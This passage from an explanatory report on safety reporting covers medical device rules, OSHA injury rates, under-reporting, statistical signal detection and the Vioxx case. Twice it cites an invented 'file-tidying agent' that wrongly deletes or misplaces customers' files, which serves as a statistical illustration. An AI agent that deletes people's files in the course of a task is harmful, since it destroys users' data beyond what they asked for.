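The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports that Parliament was expected to vote that month. Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026) explains that an evaluation found that the existing rules created unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. There is therefore a good case for cutting some of the work, but the change for class IIa would remove the fixed date that makes a late report easy to spot.

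### When a summary is good enough

Industry argues that repeated reports of a known fault, such as the same battery failure, take time to write and read but add very little information. Some companies and trade groups therefore wanted the FDA to make every device eligible for summary reporting unless it had a specific reason not to. The FDA accepts much of the argument. It receives over two million device reports a year, most of them about malfunctions, and believes that summaries make trends easier to see.

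The argument is convincing about causes but less so about frequency. The five-hundredth report may add nothing new about how the battery fails, but it could be very important that there are 500 reports rather than 50. A summary can leave out the repeated descriptions, but it has to keep an accurate count. The savings are also smaller than the 87% fall in the pilot suggests, because companies must still investigate every reportable malfunction and keep a file on it. One commenter objected to having to process each complaint twice, once to decide whether it was reportable and again for the quarterly summary.

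A known fault does not by itself justify replacing single reports with a summary. Alternative Summary Reporting covered events that were well known to the FDA but not to most surgeons. The European test has a similar weakness, because incidents can be common and well documented without anyone understanding why they happen. A safer rule would require the company to find the cause before it switches to summaries, and to publish the totals in the same place as the single reports.

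Summaries are poorly suited to serious injuries, even when the fault is familiar, because the cause of a particular injury is often disputed. When a stapler failed during a lung operation in 2012, Covidien argued that the surgeon had misused it. After a woman bled to death in 2013, the company argued that her husband could not prove a specific defect, and by then the stapler was gone. A line of codes cannot settle such a dispute, but a detailed report written within weeks might at least preserve some of the evidence.

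A company also needs to return to single reports when the fault changes or the remedy fails, and the FDA's five conditions cover this well. But they depend heavily on the company to decide whether a malfunction is new and whether it hurt anyone. The FDA can check those decisions against the company's files if the company has kept them.

The FDA's summaries also lack a measure of exposure, because the form does not include sales figures. A European PSUR does include them, but under the Commission's proposal the authorities could wait two years for updated figures.

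## Turning workplace injury counts into rates

NHTSA declined to collect mileage and the FDA's malfunction summaries contain no sales figures, so readers cannot turn either agency's counts into rates. OSHA's counts are more useful because many American employers send the agency both a prompt report of each death or severe injury and an annual summary that includes total hours worked.

### Two reports to one agency

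Even the smallest employers must report a death within eight hours, and a hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. The time limit starts once the employer knows about the injury and knows that work caused it. A lost fingertip counts as an amputation even if surgeons reattach it, but a hospital stay only for observation does not count as a hospitalization.

The rule in the eCFR also has time limits that exclude many illnesses. A death counts only if it happens within 30 days of the incident, and a hospitalization only if it happens within 24 hours. If a cleaner inhales a toxic gas on Monday and enters hospital on Wednesday, the employer does not have to report it. Most crashes on public roads are also exempt. The report includes the name of the workplace, the time and place, the names of the people hurt and a brief description, but not the number of people who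 work there or their hours.

The annual summary starts with a log, Form 300. Employers with more than ten workers, except in certain industries, use it to list every work-related injury or illness that leads to death, loss of consciousness, time off, lighter duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. These are called recordable cases. Form 301 describes each case in more detail. At the end of the year, the employer totals the log on Form 300A and enters the average number of employees and the hours they worked.

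Only some employers have to send these forms to OSHA. eCFR's *Electronic submission of Employer Identification Number (EIN) and injury and illness records* sets out three groups, each with a deadline of March 2 for the previous year's data:

| Employees at the workplace | Industry | What the employer sends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 249 | On OSHA's list of covered industries | Form 300A |
| 250 or more | Any industry that must keep records | Form 300A |
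| 100 or more | On a separate list of high-hazard industries | Details from Forms 300 and 301, as well as any Form 300A due |

As of mid-July 2026, OSHA had last amended this rule in July 2023. The rule also applies in states that run their own workplace safety programmes. In Michigan, one such state, a paper copy of the summary does not replace the online filing, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* (2026).

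The changes in 2025 and 2026 were minor. In July 2025 OSHA withdrew a proposal to give musculoskeletal disorders, such as strained backs and damaged tendons, their own column on the log. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to COVID-19 in Healthcare Settings* (2025), published the same month, proposed removing the agency's emergency COVID-19 standard and the reporting rules that came with it. Since March 31, 2026, according to the compliance firm J. J. Keller, OSHA has stopped citing employers who fail to report COVID-19 deaths and hospitalizations. A fall in those reports after that date would therefore be weak evidence that the disease had declined.

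### From cases to a rate

The standard formula for an injury rate is:

incidence rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred people who each work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours in total, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. The formula uses hours because a headcount would count someone who works one shift a week the same as someone who works five.

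Suppose that a furniture workshop and a large parcel depot each send OSHA two severe-injury reports in a year:

| | Workshop | Depot |
|---|---|---|
| Severe-injury reports | 2 | 2 |
| Recordable cases | 30 | 60 |
| Hours worked | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Recordable cases per 200,000 hours | 15 | 3 |
| Severe injuries per 200,000 hours | 1 | 0.1 |

Per hour worked, people at the workshop are five times as likely to have a recordable injury as people at the depot. The depot has twice as many recordable cases, but it has the equivalent of 2,000 full-time workers and the workshop has only 200. The two sites look equally dangerous if judged only by their severe-injury reports.

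The severe injury rate, calculated from the same hours, is ten times as high at the workshop. That figure is much less reliable than a comparison based on the 30 recordable cases, though many of those may be minor, because one fewer accident at the workshop would have halved it.

A second rate, known as DART, uses the same formula but counts only cases that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer. *COVID-19* (2023), an audit of warehouse safety by the US Labor Department's inspector general, gives both rates for 2021. Warehouses had 5.5 recordable cases per 100 workers, against 2.7 across all industries. Their DART rate was 4.6, against 1.7 for private industry. So warehouse workers were hurt more often, and a larger share of their injuries kept them from their normal jobs.

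### What the prompt reports revealed

Until 2015, employers had to report a hospitalization only if a single incident hospitalized at least three workers. *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (Michaels, 2016) evaluated the first year of the broader rule that followed. Employers submitted 10,388 reports, including 7,636 of hospitalizations and 2,644 of amputations. OSHA inspected the workplace in about a third of cases and asked the employer to investigate and propose a remedy in 62%.

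Some findings did not depend on rates. Staff in OSHA's southeastern region noticed that workers in supermarket delis and restaurants kept losing fingertips to food slicers, and sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations. At one food plant in Georgia, a worker lost a finger, another lost a hand and a third suffered burns and cuts, all within six weeks. OSHA would not have heard about any of these injuries under the old rule.

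David Michaels headed OSHA at the time, so the agency was evaluating its own programme. He was confident that the responses had prevented many thousands of injuries, but he supported this with individual stories and had no comparison group. A later audit, Department of Labor OIG's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018), estimated that in 87% of the investigations left to employers, OSHA either had not justified that choice or had closed the case without enough evidence that the employer had fixed the hazard.

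The first-year evaluation also ranked industries by number of reports. General hospitals came sixth, with 221. National Nurses United, a union, pointed out that the ranking did not account for how many people each industry employs, and hospitals employ millions.

OSHA later tried to solve this problem with employment figures from other agencies. Its *Severe Injury Report* covers 70,206 reports from 2015 to 2021. Manufacturing had by far the most reports, 23,115, but mining and oil and gas extraction had the highest rate. The rate there was 45.3 reports a year per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 26.5 in manufacturing.

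The injury counts and workforce figures behind these rates appear to cover different groups of workers. The manufacturing figures imply a workforce of about 12.5 million, roughly every manufacturing worker in the United States, but the injury reports come mainly from places under federal OSHA, which have only about half of the country's workers. If so, the true rates are perhaps twice as high. The ranking may also be off, since a lot of American oil and gas comes from Texas and North Dakota, both under federal OSHA, while many miners' injuries are reported to a separate mining agency. Denominators from another source are better than none, but they have to cover the same people as the counts. Using an employer's own hours worked avoids this problem and allows comparisons between individual workplaces.

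### Comparing Amazon with other warehouses

OSHA publishes the annual summaries by workplace, so anyone can add up a company's cases and hours. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions that campaigns against Amazon's working conditions, did this in its 2021 report *Primed for Pain*. It calculated that Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2020, a rate nearly 80% higher than at other warehouse employers. It counted an injury as serious if the worker needed time off or different duties.

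Amazon had already told reporters in 2019 that its rates were high because it had decided to record even small injuries, while warehouse companies commonly under-record theirs. This could be partly true. If Amazon recorded every serious injury, its competitors would have had to leave out about 44% of theirs for the real rates to be equal. But in December 2022 OSHA cited Amazon for 14 recordkeeping violations at six warehouses, including failures to record injuries, which makes the explanation harder to accept.

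The comparison also depends on whether the industry average includes the company being measured. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labor committee, led by Bernie Sanders, reported that Amazon's injury rate in 2023 was over 30% above the warehouse industry's average and nearly twice the rate at other companies' warehouses. Both can be true because Amazon is a large part of the average. A company with 40% of an industry's hours and twice the injury rate of its competitors would be only 43% above the industry average.

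Amazon said the Senate report was factually wrong and that its US rate of recordable injuries had fallen by 28% since 2019. That decline may indicate that its warehouses are becoming safer, but even after a large fall, a company's rate can still be higher than its competitors'. Amazon also prefers to compare itself with other very large warehouses. Size may well affect injury rates, but Amazon's own sites make up much of that group, so the company is partly comparing itself with its own warehouses.

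In the warehouse audit, the inspector general's staff found no annual summary from any of the 67 Amazon sites that OSHA had inspected and classed as online retailers, each of which had at least 250 employees. Yet Amazon had filed summaries for hundreds of sites, which is how the unions could calculate its rate. Some of the 67 may have filed under another name or industry code, though the auditors don't explain the gap. Companies choose their own industry code, and online retailers report far fewer injuries than warehouses do, so a building that looks average among warehouses can look dangerous among online retailers.

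### Injuries that never reach OSHA

GAO estimated that OSHA received fewer than half of the required summaries for 2018, up from 42% for 2017 and 35% for 2016. These estimates are probably too high. The census data behind them include only people employed during one week of March, while OSHA's rule counts everyone employed at any time in the year, so more workplaces probably owed a summary than GAO estimated.

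Confusion about who must file explains some of this. OSHA officials told GAO that about a quarter of the summaries they received came from workplaces that didn't have to send one. But employers also have little to fear if they don't file. OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that had apparently failed to submit a summary in 2019 and posted reminders to about 27,000 of them. Over 21 months it issued 255 citations for not filing. The inspector general's warehouse audit found that OSHA inspected an average of 379 out of 239,886 suspected non-filers, or about one in 630. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that the inspector general was still pointing to missing employer data in November 2026.

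Some of the submitted summaries are hard to believe. The warehouse audit found 195 warehouse and online-retail sites, with between 100 and 1,935 employees, whose summaries for a pandemic year listed no injuries or illnesses. At the average warehouse rate for 2020, a site with 100 full-time workers would have about five cases, and one with 1,935 would have more than 90. OSHA could find such sites in minutes by sorting the summaries by size and looking for zeros, but it had not been checking the summaries for accuracy.

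Researchers estimate how many injuries are missing from employers' reports by comparing the reports with other records, such as insurers' compensation claims and hospital files, which may include an injury whether or not the employer tells OSHA. In Massachusetts, the state health department used compensation claims to identify 120 of the most serious work-related amputations. Employers had reported only 38 of them (32%) to OSHA. The inspector general asked 26 states with their own programmes about under-reporting. Nine replied, and three of those used compensation data to look for it. One estimated that employers failed to report less than 25% of injuries, and another put the figure at about half.

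Michaels thought perhaps half or more of all severe injuries went unreported, again partly on the basis of compensation claims. The inspector general repeats this figure, so the two are not separate estimates. There is strong evidence of large gaps in reporting, but little to support any particular national percentage.

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of the injuries missing from both. Suppose that OSHA has reports of 50 amputations in a state, insurers have claims for 80, and 20 appear on both lists. OSHA therefore heard about a quarter of the insurers' cases. If it heard about a quarter of all the others too, its 50 reports represent 200 amputations:

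estimated total = cases on first list × cases on second list ÷ cases on both

This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. It probably does, because a company that helps a worker claim compensation is also more likely to call OSHA. That would make the estimate too low. Failing to match records of the same injury, perhaps because of a misspelt name, makes the estimate too high.

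In 2006 Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues used this method with several sets of Michigan records. They estimated that the national injury survey, which relies on employers' logs, missed up to 68% of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses. The study didn't test the reports to OSHA, but the annual summaries come from the same logs, so an injury that is never logged will be missing from both the survey and the summaries.

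### Checking one report against the other

Employers who keep a log must enter every severe injury on it, including those they have already reported to OSHA. If the furniture workshop reports an amputation in June and then files a summary with no cases, the summary must be wrong. If it files no summary, the June report at least gives OSHA the name and address of a workplace that may have to file one, which is useful because OSHA has no reliable list of who must file. The June report doesn't give the number of employees, but OSHA normally contacts the employer about the injury and could ask then.

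OSHA can also check in the other direction, by looking for amputations and hospital stays that appear in employers' case records but were not reported within 24 hours. Larger workplaces in high-hazard industries have sent OSHA the details of individual cases since 2024, and Form 301 has a question about whether the worker stayed in hospital overnight as an in-patient. Some mismatches will be innocent, for example when the worker entered hospital three days after the accident or was hurt in a road crash.

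But OSHA often finds a mismatch too late to impose a fine. It must issue a citation within six months of a violation, and in 2012 a federal appeals court rejected its argument that a failure to record an injury continues for as long as the employer has to keep the record. An employer that hides an amputation in January and submits its forms on March 2 of the next year can no longer be cited for failing to report it. OSHA could still cite failures since early September, but only if it finished its inspection before the six-month limit passed for those too.

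OSHA doesn't always use the penalties it has, either. The 2018 audit looked at 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers reported two to 47 days after the incident. It found that OSHA should have imposed a penalty in 17 of these cases but didn't. The Department of Labor OIG recommended that OSHA train its staff to detect under-reporting, and federal records still list that recommendation as open.

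### Rewards for a low rate

The same rate that helps OSHA find dangerous workplaces gives employers a reason to hide injuries. In fiscal year 2019, OSHA's list for its most thorough planned inspections had 3,022 workplaces, of which 2,176 had high rates, 750 had apparently not filed and 96 had suspiciously low rates. The 750 came from almost 239,000 suspected non-filers, so, as GAO noted, an employer with many injuries was less likely to be listed if it filed nothing. Large companies also often refuse to hire contractors whose injury rates are above a set limit, so a small firm can lose a contract because of one extra case.

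The rate is fairly easy to manipulate because it depends on the line between first aid and medical treatment. If a nurse closes a cut with adhesive strips, that is first aid and the case may not be recordable, but stitches would make it recordable. According to Claims Journal's *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks* (2009), health providers told GAO that companies had pressed them to withhold treatment to keep injuries off the record, which harms workers' care as well as the data.

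Workers also have reasons not to report injuries. Some employers offer a bonus to teams that go a month without a recordable injury, so a worker who reports a sprained wrist may cost ten colleagues their bonus. OSHA reviewed injury records between 2009 and 2012 and found recordkeeping violations at close to half of the sites it inspected. Interviews with employees suggested that the main causes of under-reporting were fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programmes.

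If the workshop introduced such a prize and half of its recordable cases were left out of the log, its rate would fall from 15 to 7.5 even though the work was no safer. OSHA would probably still learn of the two severe injuries, because an amputation is much harder to hide than a sprain. A sharp fall in reported minor injuries while severe ones stay level is therefore a reason to inspect the log, although a site this small would need several years of data to rule out chance.

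OSHA forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting injuries. In a 2018 memo, it said employers may reward low injury rates if they also take steps to make workers feel free to report, such as training managers not to retaliate. Rewarding something other than the rate is safer. After OSHA inspections in the first year of severe-injury reports, some employers stopped giving prizes for having no reported injuries and began rewarding workers who found and fixed hazards.

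## Finding a pattern in pooled reports

An injury or crash rate shows how often something happened, but not whether a rise is more than chance. To judge that, analysts calculate how often chance alone would produce a count at least as high as the one they see. Pooling reports makes this test much more sensitive.

### Two overdoses at each of three companies

Imagine that three companies sell the same kind of infusion pump. From past experience, each expects about 0.67 accidental overdoses a year, or two every three years, and this year each has two. If overdoses are rare and one does not make another more likely, their number follows the Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is:

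P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. To find the probability of two or more overdoses, add the probabilities of none and one, then subtract the total from 1. The pooled calculation works in the same way:

| | One company | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Expected overdoses | 0.67 | 2 |
| Actual overdoses | 2 | 6 |
| Probability of fewer | 0.5134 + 0.3423 = 0.856 | 0.135 + 0.271 + 0.271 + 0.180 + 0.090 + 0.036 = 0.983 |
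| Probability of at least this many | 0.144 | 0.017 |

A company would see two or more overdoses by chance alone about one year in seven, so none of the three has much reason to worry. Together, though, they would see six or more by chance only about one year in 60. The count is three times the expected number in both columns. Pooling doesn't change that ratio, but it makes chance a less plausible explanation. EU regulators benefit in the same way when they assess all the PSURs on one substance together.

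The figure in the bottom row is the p-value, the chance of a count at least this high if nothing is wrong. This is not the same as the chance that nothing is wrong. Researchers often call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, but that threshold is only a convention.

The test can also mislead if the expected number is uncertain. In the invented example of the file-tidying agent, customers sent 18 reports about backup folders in a quarter when about three were expected. The Poisson formula puts the chance of that at less than one in 200 million. But the figure of three came from only two reports in the previous quarter. A fairer calculation considers how all 20 reports would divide between the two quarters. If nothing had changed, we would expect three reports in the second quarter for every two in the first, so each report had a 60% chance of falling in the second.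 The chance that at least 18 of the 20 would do so is about 0.004. That is still a good reason to investigate, but the first calculation greatly exaggerated the evidence. If one customer sent 14 of the 18 reports, the reports are not independent, and the test should not treat them as 18 separate events.

### No incidents in 3,000 uses

A clean record also has a margin of error. If the risk per use is p, the chance of getting through n uses without an incident is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

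(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × p ≈ 3, and so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if 3,000 uses produce no incident, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 1,000 per use. A product with that risk and a million uses a month would cause about 1,000 incidents a month, so a successful small trial is weak evidence of safety at large scale.

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed and reported any incident. If only a quarter of incidents are reported to the company, 3,000 uses without a report provide as much evidence as 750 uses with complete reporting, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 250.

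### When nobody knows the exposure

In 2004 Health Canada asked Pfizer for more safety data on the painkiller Celebrex after receiving more than 100 reports of harm in five years, including 19 of heart attack, cardiac arrest or heart failure. According to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*, a Pfizer official replied that doctors had prescribed the drug to over 40 million patients worldwide. Canadian reports should be compared with the number of Canadian patients, and even that comparison would not show how many heart attacks went unreported.

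Analysts often get around the missing exposure by comparing the mix of reports. The method is called disproportionality analysis. Suppose that a database has 500 reports about one drug and 100,000 about all others:

| | Reports naming the reaction | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

Dividing 4% by 1% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. With the usual mix of reports, five of the 500 would have included the reaction. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

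But the ratio does not mean that the drug makes the reaction four times as likely. If patients sent another 500 reports about the drug, all of them about nausea, the reaction's share would fall to 2% and the ratio to 2, even though the reaction was just as common as before. The comparison group can distort the ratio too. If a notorious drug in that group drew 3,000 more reports of the same reaction, the share for other drugs would rise to 3.9% and the ratio would fall to about 1. Analysts call this masking, and can check for it by removing the notorious drug and recalculating.

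The people who report may also differ between products. *Ephedrae Herba-Associated Adverse Events*, a 2026 study of South Korean reports, compared 379 reports on herbal products containing ephedra with 644 on other herbal products. Pharmacists sent 60.7% of the ephedra reports and 37.0% of the others, and pharmacists may well notice different symptoms than patients do. The patients taking each product can differ too. *Comparative Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Selected Cardiotoxicity Signals Associated with Doxorubicin and Epirubicin* found that women accounted for 85.5% of EU database reports on epirubicin, a cancer drug, and 55.1% of those on the related drug doxorubicin, so a difference in reported heart problems could come partly from who takes each drug.

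It is not always clear which drug a report is about. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, experts judged 50 US reports that each listed several drugs. They named one main suspect in 17 reports, more than one in 28, and none in five.

Small numbers can also make ratios misleading. One report where analysts expected 0.05 gives a ratio of 20, which looks far worse than the ratio of 4 from 20 reports where they expected five. Bayesian methods pull ratios towards 1, most strongly when there are few reports. In the version from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, analysts add 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number. The single report then gives 1.5 ÷ 0.55, or 2.7, and the 20 reports give 20.5 ÷ 5.5, or 3.7. These methods greatly reduce false alarms from tiny counts, but they don't correct for masking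 or differences between patients.

### Testing twenty categories at once

If analysts use a significance threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 will raise an alarm even when nothing is wrong. A company that tests 20 unrelated incident categories therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, because the chance of having none is 0.95^20, or 36%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The pump companies' p-value of 0.017 would be above this threshold if overdoses were one of 20 categories the analysts had searched, but it would be below the original 0.05 threshold if they had planned to test only overdoses.

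The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories and does not try to prevent every false alarm. Analysts rank the p-values from lowest to highest and compare each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With 20 categories and a 5% limit, the thresholds start at 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075. If the three lowest p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, this method would flag all three, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

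Testing the data repeatedly has a similar effect. If a company tests each month's new incidents separately, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retesting a growing total adds less risk because each test reuses most of the same data, but five such tests still raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this by deciding in advance how to divide the 5% among the planned tests. Some vaccine programmes test their data every week, with a threshold strict enough to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

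All these corrections make real problems harder to find. With two overdoses expected, it takes six to raise an alarm under the ordinary threshold and eight under the Bonferroni threshold for 20 categories. If the true risk had tripled, the Bonferroni threshold would reduce the chance of detecting it in one year from 55% to 26%. A sensible compromise is to use a loose threshold to decide what to investigate and a strict one to decide what to conclude. When analysts happen to notice a pattern, they can also test it on the next period's data, which didn't suggest the pattern in the first place.

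### Rises that come from the reporting

No statistical correction helps when only the reporting has changed and the incidents have not. Publicity can change reporting very quickly. In New Zealand, the maker of the thyroid drug Eltroxin changed its inactive ingredients in 2007. Reports of side effects rose from a handful in three decades to more than a thousand in about 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but nobody could have judged the size of the problem from the number of reports.

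Rules and attention can change reporting more slowly. *Serious Adverse Events Reporting in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* found that the share of colorectal cancer trials reporting serious adverse events rose over 26 years. The study suggests that stricter rules and greater attention to drug safety may explain the rise. Of the trials started by drug companies, 57.6% reported such events, compared with 20.7% of those started by researchers. This difference in reporting does not show that company trials were almost three times as dangerous.

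Better detection can also make it look as if safety has worsened. In the file-tidying example, customers reported 60 of 240 wrongful deletions in the second quarter. If the company had replaced the button with an automatic log check that caught every wrongful deletion, the count would have quadrupled. Redefining deletions to include files moved to the wrong folder would also raise the count.

Analysts can often recognise a false trend by sorting incidents by the date they happened. After a news story, for example, many new reports may describe events from years earlier. Analysts can also look at similar products that the news did not mention. When a definition or detection method changes, the company should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one period, because otherwise nobody can compare the figures from before and after the change. A periodic report should state the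 date of the change next to the figures it affects.

### Why most single reports from drug trials say little

US rules on drug trials treat some events as meaningful only in aggregate. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires a company testing an investigational drug to send the FDA and the participating doctors a prompt report of any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected. The company has 15 days after it determines that a report is due, or seven days after first receiving the information if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. An event counts as a suspected reaction only if some evidence links it to the drug. The evidence required depends on the type of event:

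| Type of event | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and strongly associated with drugs | One case | Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction |
| Not usually associated with drugs, but rare in the people taking this one | One or more cases | Tendon rupture |
| Common in such patients anyway | A higher rate with the drug than in a comparison group | Heart attack in older patients |

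*New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article about the rule, gives the example of an elderly trial participant who has a heart attack. Nobody can tell from that case alone whether the drug caused it. Companies must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction, and detecting one again requires pooled data.

For a common event, the rule's 15-day period starts only after the company has analysed the pooled data and concluded that the drug may be responsible. A company that rarely analyses the data can therefore report very late without missing the deadline.

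The FDA introduced the rule in 2010 because companies were sending it large numbers of single reports that revealed nothing about the drug. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jarow and colleagues, all FDA staff, tested whether this had changed. The agency's cancer and blood-disease office received an average of 17,686 prompt reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and the number per drug programme rose slightly after the new rule. The researchers audited 160 randomly selected reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative.

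Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, writes that in 54% of the 160 reports, the reaction was already in the drug's documentation. Only 38 reports met all three criteria by describing an event that was serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug. Of those, 16 described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients anyway, which left the 22.

A sample of 160 is large enough to show that most of the reports were uninformative. Allowing for chance, the true share of informative reports was probably between 9% and 20%. But the sample came from one office, and cancer patients have many serious medical problems with or without an experimental drug, so the share may be higher in other fields. The FDA also used its own definition of "informative". The audit is a good reason to stop urgently sending each uninformative report to every doctor in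 the trial, but not to stop recording these cases, because a report of a heart attack that is useless alone may still be needed for the total.

Companies over-report partly because they can get into trouble for leaving something out. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said in WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA* (2022) that anxiety played a part, but that the main reason was the difficulty of the task, especially for small companies without safety experts. Jarow and colleagues also blamed legal liability, different rules in different countries and unclear thresholds for aggregate reports. Temple has also said that companies' reports have improved, according to Pink Sheet's *IND Safety Reporting* (2018), though an official's impression is much weaker evidence than an audit.

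### The 2025 guidance and its critics in Europe

In December 2025, the FDA issued *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), guidance for companies that replaced guidance from 2012. Like most FDA guidance, it is not binding. *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, a summary by Prometrika, a company that runs trials, highlights the advice to write a safety surveillance plan for each drug and to hold and document regular reviews. This should help with companies that review safety data too rarely, though a plan can still schedule infrequent reviews.

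The FDA (2025) says it revised the recommended methods of aggregate analysis to reduce the need for "unblinding". In a blinded trial, patients and doctors do not know who is taking the drug, because knowing can bias the results. But someone must know in order to compare patients who take the drug with those who don't. A company can avoid unblinding at first by comparing the total number of events in both groups with the number it would expect without the drug.

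In a trial with 2,000 patients, half of them on the drug, and a normal heart attack risk of 1%, the company would expect 20 heart attacks if the drug had no effect on that risk. If the drug doubles the risk, the expected total rises to 30, with about 10 in the comparison group and 20 in the drug group. The Poisson probability of 30 or more when 20 are expected is about 0.02, so a total of 30 would give the company reason to unblind the data and compare the groups. The method depends heavily on the estimate of normal risk. If the true figure for these patients was 1.5%, the company should have expected 30 heart attacks even if the drug had no effect.

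European regulators still want every individual report of a serious, unexpected suspected reaction. In the US, whether a reaction is reported depends on the company's judgement of its cause, whereas in Europe it is enough for either the company or the trial doctor to suspect the drug. Ball explains in *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* that European regulators fear that they or the companies might miss a signal. Ball, who works in the industry, thinks the regulators should adopt aggregate analysis for anticipated events. The statistical argument for this is strong, but the American system relies on the company to do the analysis competently and honestly, and single reports give a regulator some means of checking it. The painkiller rofecoxib shows why a regulator might want to check.

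### When could Merck have known about Vioxx?

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 and withdrew it on September 30, 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those on a placebo. By then about 80 million people had taken it. Heart attacks are common enough among older people with arthritis that a doctor who saw one in a patient on Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug.

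Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, investigated whether the danger had been detectable earlier. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined risk each time. The results changed abruptly in 2000 with VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen:

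| Trials included | Patients | Heart attacks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| With VIGOR | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| With one more trial | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| All by the end of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| All by the end of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

By the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of the comparison groups, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 4.33. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Their p-values are not adjusted for repeated testing. If analysts had tested the data once a year from 1997 to 2001, a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.01, and the p-value at the end of 2000 was right at that threshold. However, the correction is too strict for overlapping data, so the finding is stronger than this suggests.

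The main dispute was over whether naproxen protects the heart. Merck thought it might, in which case rofecoxib could look dangerous in VIGOR while being harmless. Moan (2005), in *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?*, made this argument for Merck's Norwegian subsidiary and said that Jüni and colleagues had combined data that should not be combined. Moan also quoted the Swedish medicines agency, which had found no controlled data before the final trial to suggest that rofecoxib differed from a placebo in heart attack risk.

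The Swedish agency had a point, because Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of only 1.04 in the trials that used a placebo. But the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so those trials could not rule out a tripling of the risk. A bigger problem was that naproxen's estimated benefit was too small to explain the VIGOR result. Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen reduced the risk of heart attack by 14%. A drug with no effect on heart attacks would then seem 1 ÷ 0.86, or 1.16, times as risky as naproxen. In VIGOR, the risk with rofecoxib was about five times as high as with naproxen.

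In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues analysed only placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that the unpublished data had become available through lawsuits against Merck. Ross and colleagues counted deaths from any cause as well as heart attacks, strokes and other problems due to blood clots. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000* puts the increase in risk at 35% (p = 0.05) on data up to June 2001 and 43% on data up to September 2004. All the researchers had been consultants for people suing Merck, and the company called the study's methods flawed.

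The choice of which deaths to count also mattered. In an internal analysis in April 2001, Merck counted 34 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo in two trials of people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. The data it sent the FDA that July used a narrower method, which focused on the time when patients were taking the drug, and showed 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. A regulator that receives only the totals cannot see how much they depend on which deaths were counted.

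By the end of 2000 the evidence justified a prominent warning and a trial designed to settle the question. Whether it justified withdrawal is harder to say, because that depends on the drug's benefits and on how much proof a regulator should require. But given the pooled data, telling doctors that there was no problem was very hard to defend. According to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, Merck's Australian company faxed doctors a letter to reassure them about the drug's effects on the heart as late as September 7, 2004, three weeks before it withdrew the drug.

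### When one report is enough

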